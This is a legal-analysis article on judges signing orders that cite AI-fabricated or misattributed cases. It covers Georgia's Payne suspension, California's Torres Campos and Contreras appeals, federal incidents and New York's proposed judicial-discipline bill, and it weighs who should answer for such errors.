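The Supreme Court of Georgia issued *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* on 5 May 2026. Justice Benjamin Land wrote that the court had no rule against lawyers using AI responsibly, but that citing cases that do not exist or do not support the argument violates its rules. The court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. To return, she must complete 12 extra hours of legal education on ethics, brief writing and the proper use of AI, and then petition for reinstatement.

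The suspension applies only to the Supreme Court, but Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026) reported that District Attorney Tasha Mosley had also suspended Leslie from her role in the district attorney's office and filed a grievance with the State Bar.

The justices vacated Scott's order and told the trial court to issue a new one without any fictitious or misattributed citations. They also barred lawyers for either side from preparing it, a condition the Court of Appeals had not imposed in *Shahid*. The ban doesn't stop chambers from using AI to draft the new order.

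Court TV's *Prosecutor apologizes for fictitious cases cited by AI in Supreme Court brief* reports that Leslie had argued the state's legal positions "did not depend solely" on the false authorities. She may be right, since the signed order presumably also cited some real law. But the court did not decide whether Payne deserved a new trial, or whether Scott would have reached the same result without the fake cases. It also acted even though Payne's lawyers had not raised the problem, a failure that could have forfeited the issue in an ordinary appeal.

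The justices disagreed only on whether to admonish the District Attorney's office along with Leslie. Justice Shawn Ellen LaGrua, joined by Justice Verda Colvin, "vehemently" declined to admonish the office. She accepted that Mosley's name was on the briefs and that Mosley was ultimately responsible for her staff. But she thought a district attorney "must be able to trust and rely upon her staff", and that Mosley had done enough by apologising, disciplining Leslie and promising new policies. The majority answered in a footnote that it had admonished the office, on whose behalf Leslie had filed the documents, not Mosley personally. It also said it was puzzled that LaGrua kept calling Mosley the "elected" District Attorney, since all of Georgia's district attorneys are elected and being elected doesn't change their duties to the courts.

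LaGrua's argument would also be a good defence for a trial judge, who has to rely on lawyers to describe the law honestly. The majority did not excuse the prosecutors' office on that basis, but it did not discuss whether a judge should be held responsible for a draft that she signs. Scott had a better excuse than the office because Leslie did not work for her. The judicial conduct rule on supervision covers people under a judge's direction and control, which does not normally include an opposing party's lawyer or a prosecutor. However, her excuse was also weaker in one way, because an order has no effect until the judge signs it.

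Another footnote said that nothing in the opinion should affect disciplinary proceedings by the State Bar, the Judicial Qualifications Commission or anyone else. The commission, which investigates complaints about Georgia's judges, therefore remains free to look into Scott's conduct, though the footnote doesn't suggest that it should.

Mosley apologised to the trial court for what Leslie had told the justices, and Payne's lawyers wanted to see any record of the apology. Mosley replied that she had not discussed the facts of the case. The lawyers did not allege that the apology was improper, but the Supreme Court ordered the state to hand over any written version. Payne had good reason to want it, because the judge who received the apology would now have to rule on her motion again.

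### How a proposed order spreads an error

In both cases the false citations went from a lawyer's brief into an order. An invented case in a brief is part of one side's argument, and the judge who writes the ruling has to decide whether to use it. A proposed order presents the same argument as the judge's own findings and conclusions, so the judge can adopt the citation without having had any reason to look up the case.

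An invented citation looks more reliable once a judge has signed the order containing it. The losing side may assume that the judge or a staff attorney checked it, and an appeals court starts by presuming that the trial judge followed the law. In *Payne*, the draft went to a staff attorney and a judge, and the signed order then went to the defence. Each could have assumed that someone else had read the cases.

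Most of the court policies on AI would not have prevented these orders. Illinois generally lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it, and New York's training might at most have made a judge more suspicious. Disclosure by judges would not have helped either, because judges can only disclose AI use they know about, and there is no sign that either Georgia judge knew of any.

### Who should have answered for the orders?

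Only the lawyers were punished. Lynch had to pay $2,500, and Leslie was barred from practicing before one court for six months and lost standing in her own office. The appeals courts vacated the judges' orders. Neither appears to have asked the judge why chambers did not catch the fake cases, though the Supreme Court demanded a full explanation from the state.

This result is defensible. The false citations were in the lawyers' own filings, and judges are entitled to expect that a lawyer has at least confirmed that a cited case exists. Leslie knew that she had used AI and had not checked the output, while Scott probably knew neither. Penalizing the lawyer is also likely to prevent more errors, because the lawyer can stop a false citation before anyone else has to look for it.

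An appeals court is also a bad place to punish a judge. Its job is to correct the ruling, and the judge is not a party to the appeal and cannot defend herself there. If the commission brought formal charges, they could come before the same justices, who therefore have good reason not to comment on her conduct in advance. Checking every citation in a 37-page draft would also take up some of the time a proposed order is supposed to save.

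Peterson himself made the best argument against the result. In a February 2026 speech to Georgia's legislators, he said that lawyers who file AI-generated briefs with nonexistent cases risk serious discipline, but that the danger to the system was "relatively minimal so long as judges read the cases that are cited to them", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s chief justice suggests AI could help those without lawyers* (2026). He was more worried about fabricated recordings and photos.

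Peterson was right about fabricated citations, because a judge who tries to read a case that doesn't exist will discover the problem within minutes. But this makes the judge the main safeguard, and in both Georgia cases that safeguard had already failed when Peterson gave the speech. Scott had signed her order five months earlier. If the harm is small only when judges read the cases, a judge who doesn't read them is responsible for a good part of the harm, even though a lawyer started it.

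Peterson was talking about briefs, but the risk is greater with proposed orders because they make it easier for a judge to rule without reading the cases. The Supreme Court's response in *Payne* was to "strongly encourage" trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, bearing in mind that AI may have written them. This is good advice but not a rule, and a judge who ignores it risks another vacated order only if someone notices the error.

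Schlegel wants judges to "take full responsibility for every word we write", but it is unclear what that means for words someone else wrote. It could mean a firm duty to have someone in chambers look up every case in a proposed order before the judge signs it. This would catch fabricated cases quickly, but misattributed ones would take longer, so a court with no staff attorneys might reasonably decide to stop using proposed orders in contested cases. Penalizing judges for every missed citation would not be sensible, since it would make them afraid to sign anything.

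The errors also harmed the litigants. Shahid at least received Lynch's $2,500 and a new hearing. Payne received no money, and her appeal stopped before the justices reached her arguments. Fleischman said that Payne had strong issues for appeal and that the state's misconduct was delaying a decision on them (Scarcella, 2026, *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor*). He complained in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that because of the state's error, "my client spends months or years more in prison waiting for a resolution" (*Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court*, 2026).

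The court probably could not have avoided this. If it had upheld the order, Payne would have lost because of a document full of fake law. It could perhaps have decided the legal questions itself, but a motion for a new trial can depend on how the trial judge assessed the evidence, and the justices had no reliable account of that. Still, the delay does the prosecution little harm, because Payne stays in prison while she waits.

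### Georgia's AI report and what followed

Georgia's courts were already studying AI when these cases arose. In August 2024, then-Chief Justice Michael Boggs created a committee of judges, lawyers and court officials, which worked with the National Center for State Courts for 10 months. Its report, the Judicial Council of Georgia's *Artificial Intelligence and Georgia's Courts* (2025), came out in June, the same month as the *Shahid* decision.

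The committee recommended no immediate change to the code of judicial conduct. It thought the existing rules on bias, outside communications and supervision already dealt with some of the problems, such as a judge using AI to investigate facts. Because the technology was changing so fast, it thought it was too early to say whether the code needed revising, and recommended further study and consultation with the Judicial Qualifications Commission. Now Habersham's *Panel floats limits for artificial intelligence in Georgia courtrooms* quotes Darrell Sutton, a lawyer on the committee, as saying the rules were "well-suited to address it already".

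The committee rated closed legal research products such as Westlaw and Lexis+ generally acceptable. It rated ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot unacceptable without significant analysis and testing, along with sentencing and risk assessment tools. It rated "black box" sentencing algorithms generally unacceptable, a category that would seem to include COMPAS, the secret formula in *Loomis*. New York's list of research tools is nearly the opposite, since it approves Copilot Chat and has not approved the Lexis or Westlaw products.

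The report also included a draft policy that individual courts could adapt. It bans delegating judicial decisions to AI and requires users to report any AI tool to their direct supervisor and a working group. A first violation leads to retraining, and repeated or intentional misuse may lead to discipline under the court's personnel policies. These reporting and discipline rules would work for clerks but fit elected judges badly, because elected judges have no supervisor in the ordinary sense and Georgia does not discipline judges through personnel policies.

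The draft covers judges, staff, contractors and anyone else who uses AI for the court or "in the work of the court". Read literally, that might include a prosecutor who writes an order for a judge to sign, but the committee was probably thinking of people such as interns. The committee also recommended a compulsory inventory of all AI technology in Georgia's courts, as part of a three-year plan. An inventory would help the state avoid the situation in Cook County, where Judge Patton didn't know whether her colleagues used AI, but it would not normally include software in a district attorney's office.

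Progress since then has been slow. By January 2026, the committee had become a permanent subcommittee of the Judicial Council's technology committee (Georgia Courts Journal, *January 2026*, 2026). The subcommittee first met on 13 March, five days before the argument in *Payne* (Georgia Courts Journal, *March 2026*, 2026). It plans to teach judges how AI works, give guidance on proper and improper uses, and find practical uses in courtrooms and chambers. In August 2026, the Administrative Office of the Courts' *Subcommittee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts* page still listed resources as "coming soon."

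Some individual judges acted sooner. Eleven days after *Shahid*, Judge Schwall of the Superior Court of Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, issued the *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025). Judge Emadi of the same court issued a similar standing order (2026) in July 2026, after *Payne*. Both deal with certifying citations and expressly cover proposed orders as well as briefs, whether from lawyers or from people representing themselves.

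These orders at least address how the fake cases got in. But a lawyer who doesn't check her citations may not check them before signing a certificate either. The Georgia Supreme Court's rules already required careful checking when Leslie filed her brief there. A certificate may also do some harm if the judge takes it to mean that nobody else needs to check the citations.

No new order on Payne's motion seems to have been reported by early December 2026, seven months after the justices sent the case back. Scott has already denied the motion once, and she could deny it again for the same reasons, citing real cases this time. Payne would then have to bring the same arguments back to the Supreme Court.

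## California: what an appeal does about an invented case

In Georgia, appeals courts vacated both orders that relied on invented cases. In 2026, two panels of California's Court of Appeal also found invented cases in trial court orders, but they reached opposite results. One panel ruled against Joan Pablo Torres Campos because his own lawyer had written the invented cases into the order. The mother in *H.C. v. Contreras* won her appeal after a trial judge used a case that her lawyer had already reported as invented.

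### From a Reddit article to a court order

Torres and Leslie Munoz ended their domestic partnership in 2022, and the judgment didn't mention their dog, Kyra. Two years later Torres asked the San Diego family court for shared custody and visits. Munoz's cousin, Roxanne Bonar, represented her for free.

A friend had sent Munoz a Reddit article about pet custody by a blogger called Sassafras Patterdale. It described *Marriage of Twigg* (1984) as a "watershed" California Supreme Court decision on the emotional wellbeing of people in custody disputes. No such case exists, and the volume and page given for it lead to a criminal case. According to the appeal opinion, reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, someone read the article aloud at a family dinner, and Bonar believed it. She cited *Twigg* in a letter to Torres's lawyer, along with *Marriage of Teegarden*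 (1995). The real *Teegarden* dates from 1986 and concerns spousal support. Munoz then cited *Twigg* in her written declaration to the court. Torres answered the declaration without pointing out that the case was fictional.

A commissioner heard the dispute in September 2024, made no visitation order and told the lawyer for Torres, the losing party, to write up the ruling. Some trial courts often ask lawyers to do this, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026). The written order cited *Twigg* and *Teegarden* as the reason for considering the parties' wellbeing and stability. The commissioner approved it as matching the oral ruling.

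Bonar then cited both cases to the Court of Appeal. When Torres's side finally reported that they were invented, she insisted that *Twigg* was "a legitimate California Supreme Court case". She added a date and two more volume and page references, all false, and accused her opponent of incompetence for not finding the case. She admitted the truth only after the court told her to produce a copy. She said she had assumed that the citation "had already been vetted" because *Twigg* was in the trial court's official record.

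*Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) gives this process its name. Mixon, a managing attorney at another district of the Court of Appeal, compares it with property law, which can protect a buyer who relies in good faith on a faulty record of ownership. No similar rule can make an invented case real. In the Georgia cases, the false citations went from a brief into an order. *Twigg* did too, but new briefs then cited it after a commissioner had signed the order.

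### Why the order stood

Justice Martin Buchanan wrote the published opinion for a unanimous panel on 5 March 2026. California law gives judges discretion over who keeps a pet, but a judge abuses that discretion by misreading the law. Buchanan had "no difficulty" extending this rule to a judge who relies "in material part" on fictional cases. He did not hold that the result was wrong, since a judge might properly consider the parties' stability even without the invented cases. But those cases could have led the commissioner to give stability more weight.

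Torres still lost because the panel held that he had forfeited the point. His lawyer had drafted and submitted the order without checking its citations and never objected to them. Buchanan was confident that a timely objection would have prevented the error. The panel could have overlooked the forfeiture but thought doing so would excuse the lawyer's failure to check.

The panel fined Bonar $5,000 and told her to report the sanction to the State Bar. Other lawyers had recently paid $1,500 and $1,750 for citing fabricated cases, but Bonar had defended hers after learning of the problem and never fully explained the extra details. The money went to the court, not to Torres. His lawyer, whose mistake had lost him the argument, paid nothing. The Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that the commissioner had by then become a Superior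 Court judge. The opinion imposed no consequence for signing the order.

Buchanan called it "imperative for both the court and the parties" to verify that the citations in every order are genuine and support the points they are cited for. That covers misattributed citations as well as fabricated ones.

Eight days later, in an order that the State Bar of California prints ahead of the opinion, the panel expanded a footnote to discuss California's Standard 10.80 on judges' use of AI. The panel read the standard's advice on verification as applying only when judicial officers or their own staff use generative AI. It thought judges who don't use AI had just as much reason to check lawyers' proposed orders. Mixon, writing the same day, thought the standard already covered those orders because it mentions material that others prepare on a judge's behalf. The panel's reading fits the text better,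 since the advice is addressed to a judicial officer who is using AI. The original footnote had already recommended that the Judicial Council consider rules on verifying citations, particularly in orders that the parties draft.

### A judge who had been warned

In *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a California Court of Appeal case, a mother in Fresno County sought a restraining order to protect her young son from his father, who she said had hit the boy. The father denied any abuse. After four days of evidence, his lawyer filed a closing brief with two serious errors.

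The brief cited *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* (2005) on what counts as disturbing someone's peace. The mother's lawyer found a real 2004 case of that name, but it dealt with changing a custody order. The false citation should have looked odd before anyone searched for it, because it placed a 2005 decision in the fifth series of the state's appellate reports, but decisions from that period are in the fourth.

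The brief also misstated the law on abuse. A California judge can find abuse on any of four grounds: causing or attempting to cause injury, sexual assault, putting someone in reasonable fear of imminent serious injury, or other behaviour that a court may prohibit, such as harassment. The father's lawyer wrote as though every applicant had to prove the fear of injury, which would mean that a mother could prove a father had deliberately injured their child and still lose.

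Her lawyer promptly pointed out both errors, but Judge Irene Luna ruled for the father in a decision that repeated both passages almost word for word. The decision replaced "Bethany" with "Mother" but still lacked a space after a section symbol, which the appeal panel took as a sign of copying and pasting. It also omitted the word "objectively" from the sentence on fear, so somebody apparently looked at the text closely enough to edit it.

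The mother then asked for a statement of decision, a written explanation of the factual and legal grounds for a ruling, which parties can request after a trial without a jury. Luna never responded, which made the errors harder to excuse because the appeal panel had no other account of her reasoning.

On 28 May 2026 the panel reversed the ruling. It relied on *Torres Campos* for the principle that using fictional authority is an abuse of discretion, and said the errors had undermined its confidence in the outcome. It sent the case back for a different trial judge to hear and awarded the mother her costs.

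She did not get the restraining order. More than 17 months had passed since the tentative ruling, and the new judge had not heard the witnesses, so the parties may have to present much of their evidence again. The new judge could also deny the order for valid reasons. The panel quoted the rules against misleading a court but did not fine the father's lawyer. It removed Luna from the case, which was the closest it came to penalizing her, and its opinion mentions no referral to the state's judicial conduct commission.

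The opinion is also unpublished, so courts and lawyers generally can't cite it. California therefore has a published precedent about a commissioner who missed an invented case that nobody had mentioned, but none about a judge who used an invented case after a warning.

### Should a party forfeit a claim the judge could have caught?

There are good reasons for forfeiture. A trial judge can delete an invented case in minutes, while an appeal may take more than a year. Without the rule, a lawyer who spotted an invented case could keep quiet and save the issue for appeal. The temptation would be strongest for someone in the position of Torres's lawyer, who had already lost and was writing the order that her client might challenge. Nobody suggested that she left the cases in on purpose.

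The panel's reliance on her having drafted the order is less convincing. Under the California Rules of Court's *Rule 5.125. Preparation, service, and submission of order after hearing* (2026), the other side reviews such a draft to see whether it "accurately reflects" what the judge ordered. If the other side has not approved it, the judge must compare it with the court's record of the hearing. The rule doesn't require anyone to look up the cases. If the commissioner mentioned *Twigg* at the hearing, the lawyer who wrote it into the draft was reporting the ruling correctly. There is no transcript to show whether this happened, and Bonar said she couldn't remember whether anyone had argued either case at the hearing.

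Torres's lawyer could have written an accurate draft and attached a note saying that she couldn't find the cases. Her failure to say so is therefore a better ground for forfeiture than the fact that she wrote the draft.

But the commissioner said nothing about the invented case either. A judge can look up a case before signing an order that cites it, even if no party raises the issue. So the usual justification for forfeiture, that a judge can't be expected to think of every argument a party might have made, explains little here. Buchanan said that both the court and the parties had to check. Because the panel refused to excuse the lawyer's failure, the commissioner's failure had no effect on the order.

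The panel could have vacated the order and fined both lawyers. The Georgia Supreme Court did something close to this in *Payne*, where it raised the invented cases itself after the defence had missed them. But the stakes in *Payne* were much higher, and Payne's lawyer had not drafted the order. Sending *Torres Campos* back would have meant another hearing about a dog, possibly with the same result, since the commissioner had also found that Torres had no substantial relationship with Kyra. The panel's choice is defensible on those facts, though Torres bore the consequences of a mistake that his lawyer and the commissioner had both made.

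*Contreras* also suggests that Buchanan's confidence in objections is too broad. The mother's lawyer objected, as Torres's lawyer should have, but the judge used the invented case anyway, and the objection helped only on appeal.

Forfeiture would be much harder to justify if a tenant without a lawyer failed to spot an invented case in a landlord's proposed order. Buchanan called the circumstances of *Torres Campos* "highly unusual", which gives later courts a reason not to extend forfeiture to that tenant. But he also relied on the general rule that a party must object to the wording of a proposed order when it has the chance, and that rule could cover the tenant. The rule should not cover an invented case that first appears in the judge's own ruling, for example because a clerk used a chatbot, since the parties had no earlier chance to object. A strict court might still ask why they didn't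 request a correction before appealing.

A month before the decision, Mixon (2026) had proposed a different rule in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, under which a ruling based on fabricated authority would always be reversed, even without proof that the error affected the result. People like the mother in *Contreras* would then not have to argue that the error harmed them. The rule probably wouldn't have helped Torres, because a party can forfeit the right to object even to a serious error.

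### What is known about AI in the two cases

Bonar told the panel that she had been using AI among other online tools, and that some of her false information about *Twigg* and *Teegarden* may have come from it. The panel said *Teegarden* was apparently generated by AI. But *Twigg* came from the Reddit article, and nobody established where the blogger had found it. *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*, a commentary by the law firm AALRR, says that a computer program "entirely fabricated" the case law, which the evidence does not establish. There is no sign that the commissioner used AI.

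The California Court of Appeal did not mention AI in *Contreras*. A real case name with the wrong year and volume is a typical chatbot error, but a careless lawyer could also make it without AI. Luna's ruling looks like ordinary copying. As in Georgia, rules on approved tools or disclosure would probably not have prevented either ruling.

Appeals courts rarely find out how an error arose, but they can ask someone to investigate. Johnson (2026) reported in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* that California's Court of Appeal had decided in August to appoint a judge to look into AI errors in four prosecutions. Any sanctions would be against the district attorney.

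### How many rulings an appeal can reach

Torres and the mother in *Contreras* both had lawyers who took their cases as far as a written appeal decision. Most people with a bad order do not get that far. California's appeal courts decided 8,472 appeals of all kinds by written opinion in the year to June 2025 (California Courts, 2026). The state's trial courts hold about 1.4 million hearings a year in family, probate and larger civil cases alone. Many of those hearings don't produce an appealable order, but appellate justices still see a very small share of what trial judges sign. A further appeal is even less likely, since the state Supreme Court accepted only 6% of the petitions it considered in civil appeals.

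A missing transcript can also defeat an appeal. The California Courts' *Shortage of Court Reporters in California* reports that 71.3% of hearings in those cases between April 2023 and March 2026 had no word-for-word record. Torres's hearing was one of them. He had also asked the panel to adopt a new test for pet custody, which it refused to consider because he had supplied neither a transcript nor an agreed or court-settled summary of the hearing.

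An invented case is easier to prove than most errors because it appears in the written order. The panel could see the commissioner's error without a transcript of the hearing. But an appellant may still need a transcript to show that the error mattered, and hiring a private court reporter for a trial costs about $3,300 a day.

In August 2026 the California Supreme Court made this somewhat easier for people who can't afford a court reporter. If they ask for an official record, the trial court must provide a way to get one, using an electronic recording if no reporter is available. The order binds courts in four counties, including San Diego, according to the Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court orders electronic recording when court reporters unavailable* (2026). At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026) notes that the justices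 did not settle whether these litigants can also get a free transcript, so some may end up with a recording they can't afford to have transcribed.

A recording doesn't help a litigant who never finds out that a case is invented. Torres's side received *Twigg* in a letter, answered a declaration that cited it, and copied the citation into an order. They first told a court that the case did not exist at least eleven months after the hearing.

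## New York's bill to discipline judges for invented authority

None of the appeals courts in Georgia and California fined or disciplined a judge for signing an order that cited invented cases. A bill in the New York Senate, S10741, would treat such an order as judicial misconduct, but only if the judge knew that the authority was fabricated or was reckless about it. Most of the judges in the known cases seem to have been merely careless, so the bill would probably apply to few of them.

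### What the bill would prohibit

Senator Michelle Hinchey, a Democrat from Kingston, introduced the bill on 16 November 2026. According to the Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026), a judge would commit misconduct by knowingly or recklessly including, relying on or adopting fabricated legal authority in an adjudicative writing, such as a ruling. The headline is misleading, because using AI would not by itself be misconduct. A judge could use a chatbot to draft every order as long as the law in those orders was real. The rule would also cover a judge who never used AI but recklessly signed a lawyer's draft containing fabricated authority, and the word "adopting" seems to have been chosen with such drafts in mind.

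According to Bot Mutiny's blog post on the bill's text, *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026), fabricated authority includes sources that don't exist and serious false descriptions of sources that do. The bill would therefore cover the worst misattributed citations as well as invented cases and quotations. New York's model rule for lawyers' filings doesn't clearly cover both.

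The fabricated authority must also be material, meaning that it could affect the legal analysis, the outcome or a party's substantial rights. This is a fairly low bar, since nobody would have to prove that the judge would have ruled differently without it. An invented case that is the only support for evicting a tenant would easily meet it, but one added to five real cases on an undisputed point probably would not.

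The bill excludes good-faith interpretations of unsettled law, immaterial typing or clerical errors, and other immaterial errors that the judge can correct quickly without harm to anyone. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate and would have to consider the number and importance of the fabricated authorities, whether they affected the result, what training and checking procedures applied, and whether the judge repeated the error or corrected it promptly.

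The commission would use its existing constitutional powers, which include public admonition, censure and removal. It could also refer a finding of misconduct to the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, for possible impeachment. The referral power seems unnecessary, because the commission can already remove a judge, subject to review by the state's highest court, and the Assembly can already impeach one without a referral.

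The bill was in the Senate Rules Committee in mid-November and has not become law. Hinchey told the Queens Daily Eagle that she would push for it in the 2027 session. She will have to reintroduce it, because New York bills lapse at the end of each two-year legislative term and the current one ends with 2026. A spokesperson for the commission said it was reviewing the bill and had no immediate comment.

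### The federal rulings behind it

Hinchey argued in her justification for the bill that New York should act before its courts have failures like those elsewhere. The best-documented failures are the two federal rulings from New Jersey and Mississippi.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued his ruling on 30 June 2025, in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix. In a letter to Neals, Grassley (2025), the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors the defence lawyers had reported. The ruling quoted statements that the defendants said they had never made, attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and misstated the outcomes of other cases.

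Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. His chambers already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had told staff about the ban only verbally. He then put it in writing.

In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes an order that named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and attributed to the law four phrases that were not in it. The order also cited declarations from four people who, the appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist". Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant".

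Both judges said that the court had released an early draft by mistake, before the usual review. Their letters, dated a day apart, are very similar, and both describe "a draft that should have never been docketed". Neither judge explained how the court came to issue an unreviewed draft as an order.

Wingate's explanation is also incomplete. The accidental release of a draft can't explain why the corrected order he issued three days later still cited a nonexistent appeals court decision. When the state asked him to put the original back on the public docket, he refused and called its errors "clerical". He later wrote that by that he had meant failures to confirm information, not mistakes in "core legal reasoning".

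In October 2026, the federal appeals court for the region vacated Wingate's later injunction against the law and gave the case to a different judge. It cited "extraordinarily grave errors", including what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, but imposed no sanction.

Wingate's new procedure is good. A second law clerk now independently reviews every draft before he sees it, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. This should catch invented cases, and it makes misattributed ones easier to find.

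The Washington Times (2025) reported that Wingate's office had no rules on generative AI. His letter mentions this lack of rules only for litigants' filings, so it doesn't show whether the clerk broke a rule.

The federal courts issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, after both rulings. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance recommends independently verifying all AI output and warns against delegating decisions to AI. It also reminds judges that they are accountable for work done with AI's help, and suggests that they consider whether to disclose its use and to whom. The office called these "general, non-technical suggestions", and its description mentions no penalty for ignoring them. Grassley called for firmer, formal measures in a floor speech summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally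 Regulate AI Use*.

The Queens Daily Eagle also mentions an Oklahoma judge who admitted issuing fictitious citations generated by AI. It does not name the judge or the court, and Oklahoma also has federal judges, so the admission is weak evidence about state courts. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters count of at least three American cases in which judges acknowledged AI fabrications in their rulings.

Judges who admit using AI are probably a small share of those who have signed rulings citing invented authority. The judges in the Georgia and California cases did not admit using it and may never have known that AI was involved. Ben Cooper, a law professor quoted by News From The States before Wingate explained himself, thought it might be impossible to prove that someone in Wingate's chambers had used AI. Under Hinchey's bill, the commission would not have to prove AI use, only that the authority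 was fabricated and material and that the judge was at least reckless.

### When is a judge reckless?

Recklessness is a level of fault between carelessness and intent. In New York's criminal law, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregard it. Someone who fails to notice the risk is at most negligent. If the commission used this definition, it would have to show what the judge was thinking, or infer it from what she had been told.

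The Oklahoma Supreme Court has been stricter with lawyers. It reprimanded Matthew Reeves, a former law firm partner, over filings in a federal case in Alabama. According to the ruling on FindLaw, he had admitted that ChatGPT invented the citations. The Law Reporters' *Lawyer Faces Fresh Reprimand Over AI ‘Hallucination’ Filings as Fallout Widens* (2026) quotes the court's view that signing documents with unverified AI citations "shows a reckless disregard for the truth". On that approach, failing to check is itself reckless, and it hardly matters whether the lawyer thought about the risk.

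The choice between these approaches would matter a great deal to a judge who signs a proposed order without reading it. Suppose a housing judge in the Bronx has 60 cases in a day. She signs a landlord's draft order refusing a tenant more time to move out, not knowing that the main case it cites does not exist. Under the criminal definition, she could argue that she had no reason to suspect this lawyer. But New York requires its judges to take training on generative AI, and the Georgia Supreme Court has publicly warned trial judges about AI in proposed orders, so she would have difficulty denying that she knew of the risk.

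A judge who read the draft carefully and failed only to look up the case has a much better defence. She was careless, but the Oklahoma approach could still treat her as reckless.

A judge is easier to excuse when an intern secretly uses a chatbot. For example, a judge in Albany might ban AI in her chambers and have a clerk check every citation. An intern uses a chatbot on his phone anyway and hides it, the clerk skips the check one week, and an invented case ends up in a ruling. The judge did not know about the invented case and doesn't seem to have ignored a known risk. This is close to Neals's account of what happened in New Jersey. The Queens Daily Eagle wrote that New York judges in situations like his could face discipline under the bill, but if his account is accurate, the commission would probably find that the judge's staff had let her down, not that she had been reckless.

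The answer would change if she had no system for checking citations, or knew that her staff often skipped this check before releasing orders. Even if she was not reckless, she might have broken the existing rule on supervising staff.

The bill would most affect judges who ignore warnings. In *Contreras*, a California case, the mother's lawyer reported a false citation and the judge copied it into her ruling anyway. A New York judge who did the same would either have known the citation was false or have chosen not to check. Claiming not to have read the lawyer's objection would not help much, since ignoring a party's filing is also reckless. Under the bill, such a judge could face discipline as well as reversal.

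Wingate's corrected order would be a harder case. He knew the first version was unreliable but may not have known about the remaining false citation when he issued the replacement.

### What it adds to the existing rules

New York's commission can already discipline judges for misconduct in office and for conduct that harms the administration of justice. The state's conduct rules also require judges to be competent and to supervise their staff. A judge who knowingly cited an invented case could therefore face charges without a new law.

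Legal error is not a complete defence either. In *Matter of Feinberg* (2005), New York's highest court removed a Brooklyn judge who had awarded legal fees to a friend without the sworn statements that the law required. That case involved a long pattern of violations and an obvious suspicion of favouritism, whereas under Hinchey's bill a single reckless order could be enough for discipline. The commission would not have to argue about whether citing an invented case was an ordinary legal mistake.

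Hinchey described the bill to the Queens Daily Eagle as the country's first to hold judges accountable for AI use that causes "real harm". It may be the first state law written for this problem, but other states' commissions can already act under their general rules. The bill is also broader than she described, because it would apply even if no AI was used and no actual harm resulted.

The bill would do little for a litigant who lost because of an invented case. According to Bot Mutiny, a finding of misconduct would not reverse the ruling, so the litigant would still have to appeal. The litigant normally could not sue the judge either. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026) reports that a court applied immunity to such an allegation. Discipline is therefore more important, as one of the few personal consequences a judge can face.

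It is hard to know how often people already complain to conduct commissions about AI errors. New York's commission generally keeps a complaint confidential unless it leads to public discipline. Its annual reports count the letters of caution it sends to judges, but the letters are confidential. Law360 described an earlier proposal to let the commission announce formal charges sooner. It would also have extended the commission's power over judges who resign, after former Chief Judge Janet DiFiore avoided scrutiny by leaving office. S10741 would give the commission a clearer offence to investigate, but a litigant would still have to find the invented case and report it.

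### Arguments against the bill

One objection is that the bill would threaten judicial independence. Many losing parties think the judge misread the law. If a false description of a real case can be misconduct, a landlord who loses could file a complaint that the judge misdescribed the leading precedent. The commission could dismiss it, but a judge facing an election might still worry about the investigation. The possible referral to the Assembly makes this worse, because legislators may care more about whether they like a ruling than whether its citations are accurate.

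The bill applies only to knowing or reckless conduct and excludes good-faith interpretations, which answers much of this objection. A judge who reads a precedent but misinterprets it is not reckless. Legislators can already impeach a judge they dislike, though a referral from the commission would give them a more respectable reason. Dropping the referral would answer that part of the objection and barely weaken the bill, since the commission could still remove the judge.

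A related objection is that the bill would turn legal errors into misconduct, which states such as Maine try hard to avoid. This objection has little force against a rule on invented cases, because reasonable judges can disagree about what a precedent means but not about whether it exists.

The objection is stronger when a judge falsely describes a real source. In *Contreras*, the judge also copied a lawyer's misstatement of the law on abuse. That might count as a serious false description of the statute, or as the kind of mistake that appeals exist to correct. Limiting the bill to invented sources and quotations would make the line much clearer, but it would also let judges escape discipline for knowingly citing a real case for something it plainly doesn't support.

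Supporters of AI worry instead that judges will stop using helpful tools. When Neals announced his ban, some judges and law professors told Bloomberg Government for *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) that courts had more to gain from embracing the technology. A judge who fears removal might also decide that a ban is safest, even if AI would help her get through a backlog of eviction cases.

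But a ban on AI would not protect a judge from an invented case in a lawyer's draft, and one did not stop Neals's intern. Checking the citations would protect her from both, whether or not she used AI. Susan Tanner, a law professor at the University of Louisville, told The Washington Times that written policies were not enough without continuing training. The bill might encourage training, since the commission would have to consider it. But training would also make it harder for a judge who signed an unchecked order to say she didn't know the risk.

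If recklessness requires awareness of the risk, a judge may be safer from discipline if she doesn't ask how her clerks write their drafts. The commission could discourage this by treating deliberate ignorance as recklessness, especially when the judge had no procedure for checking citations.

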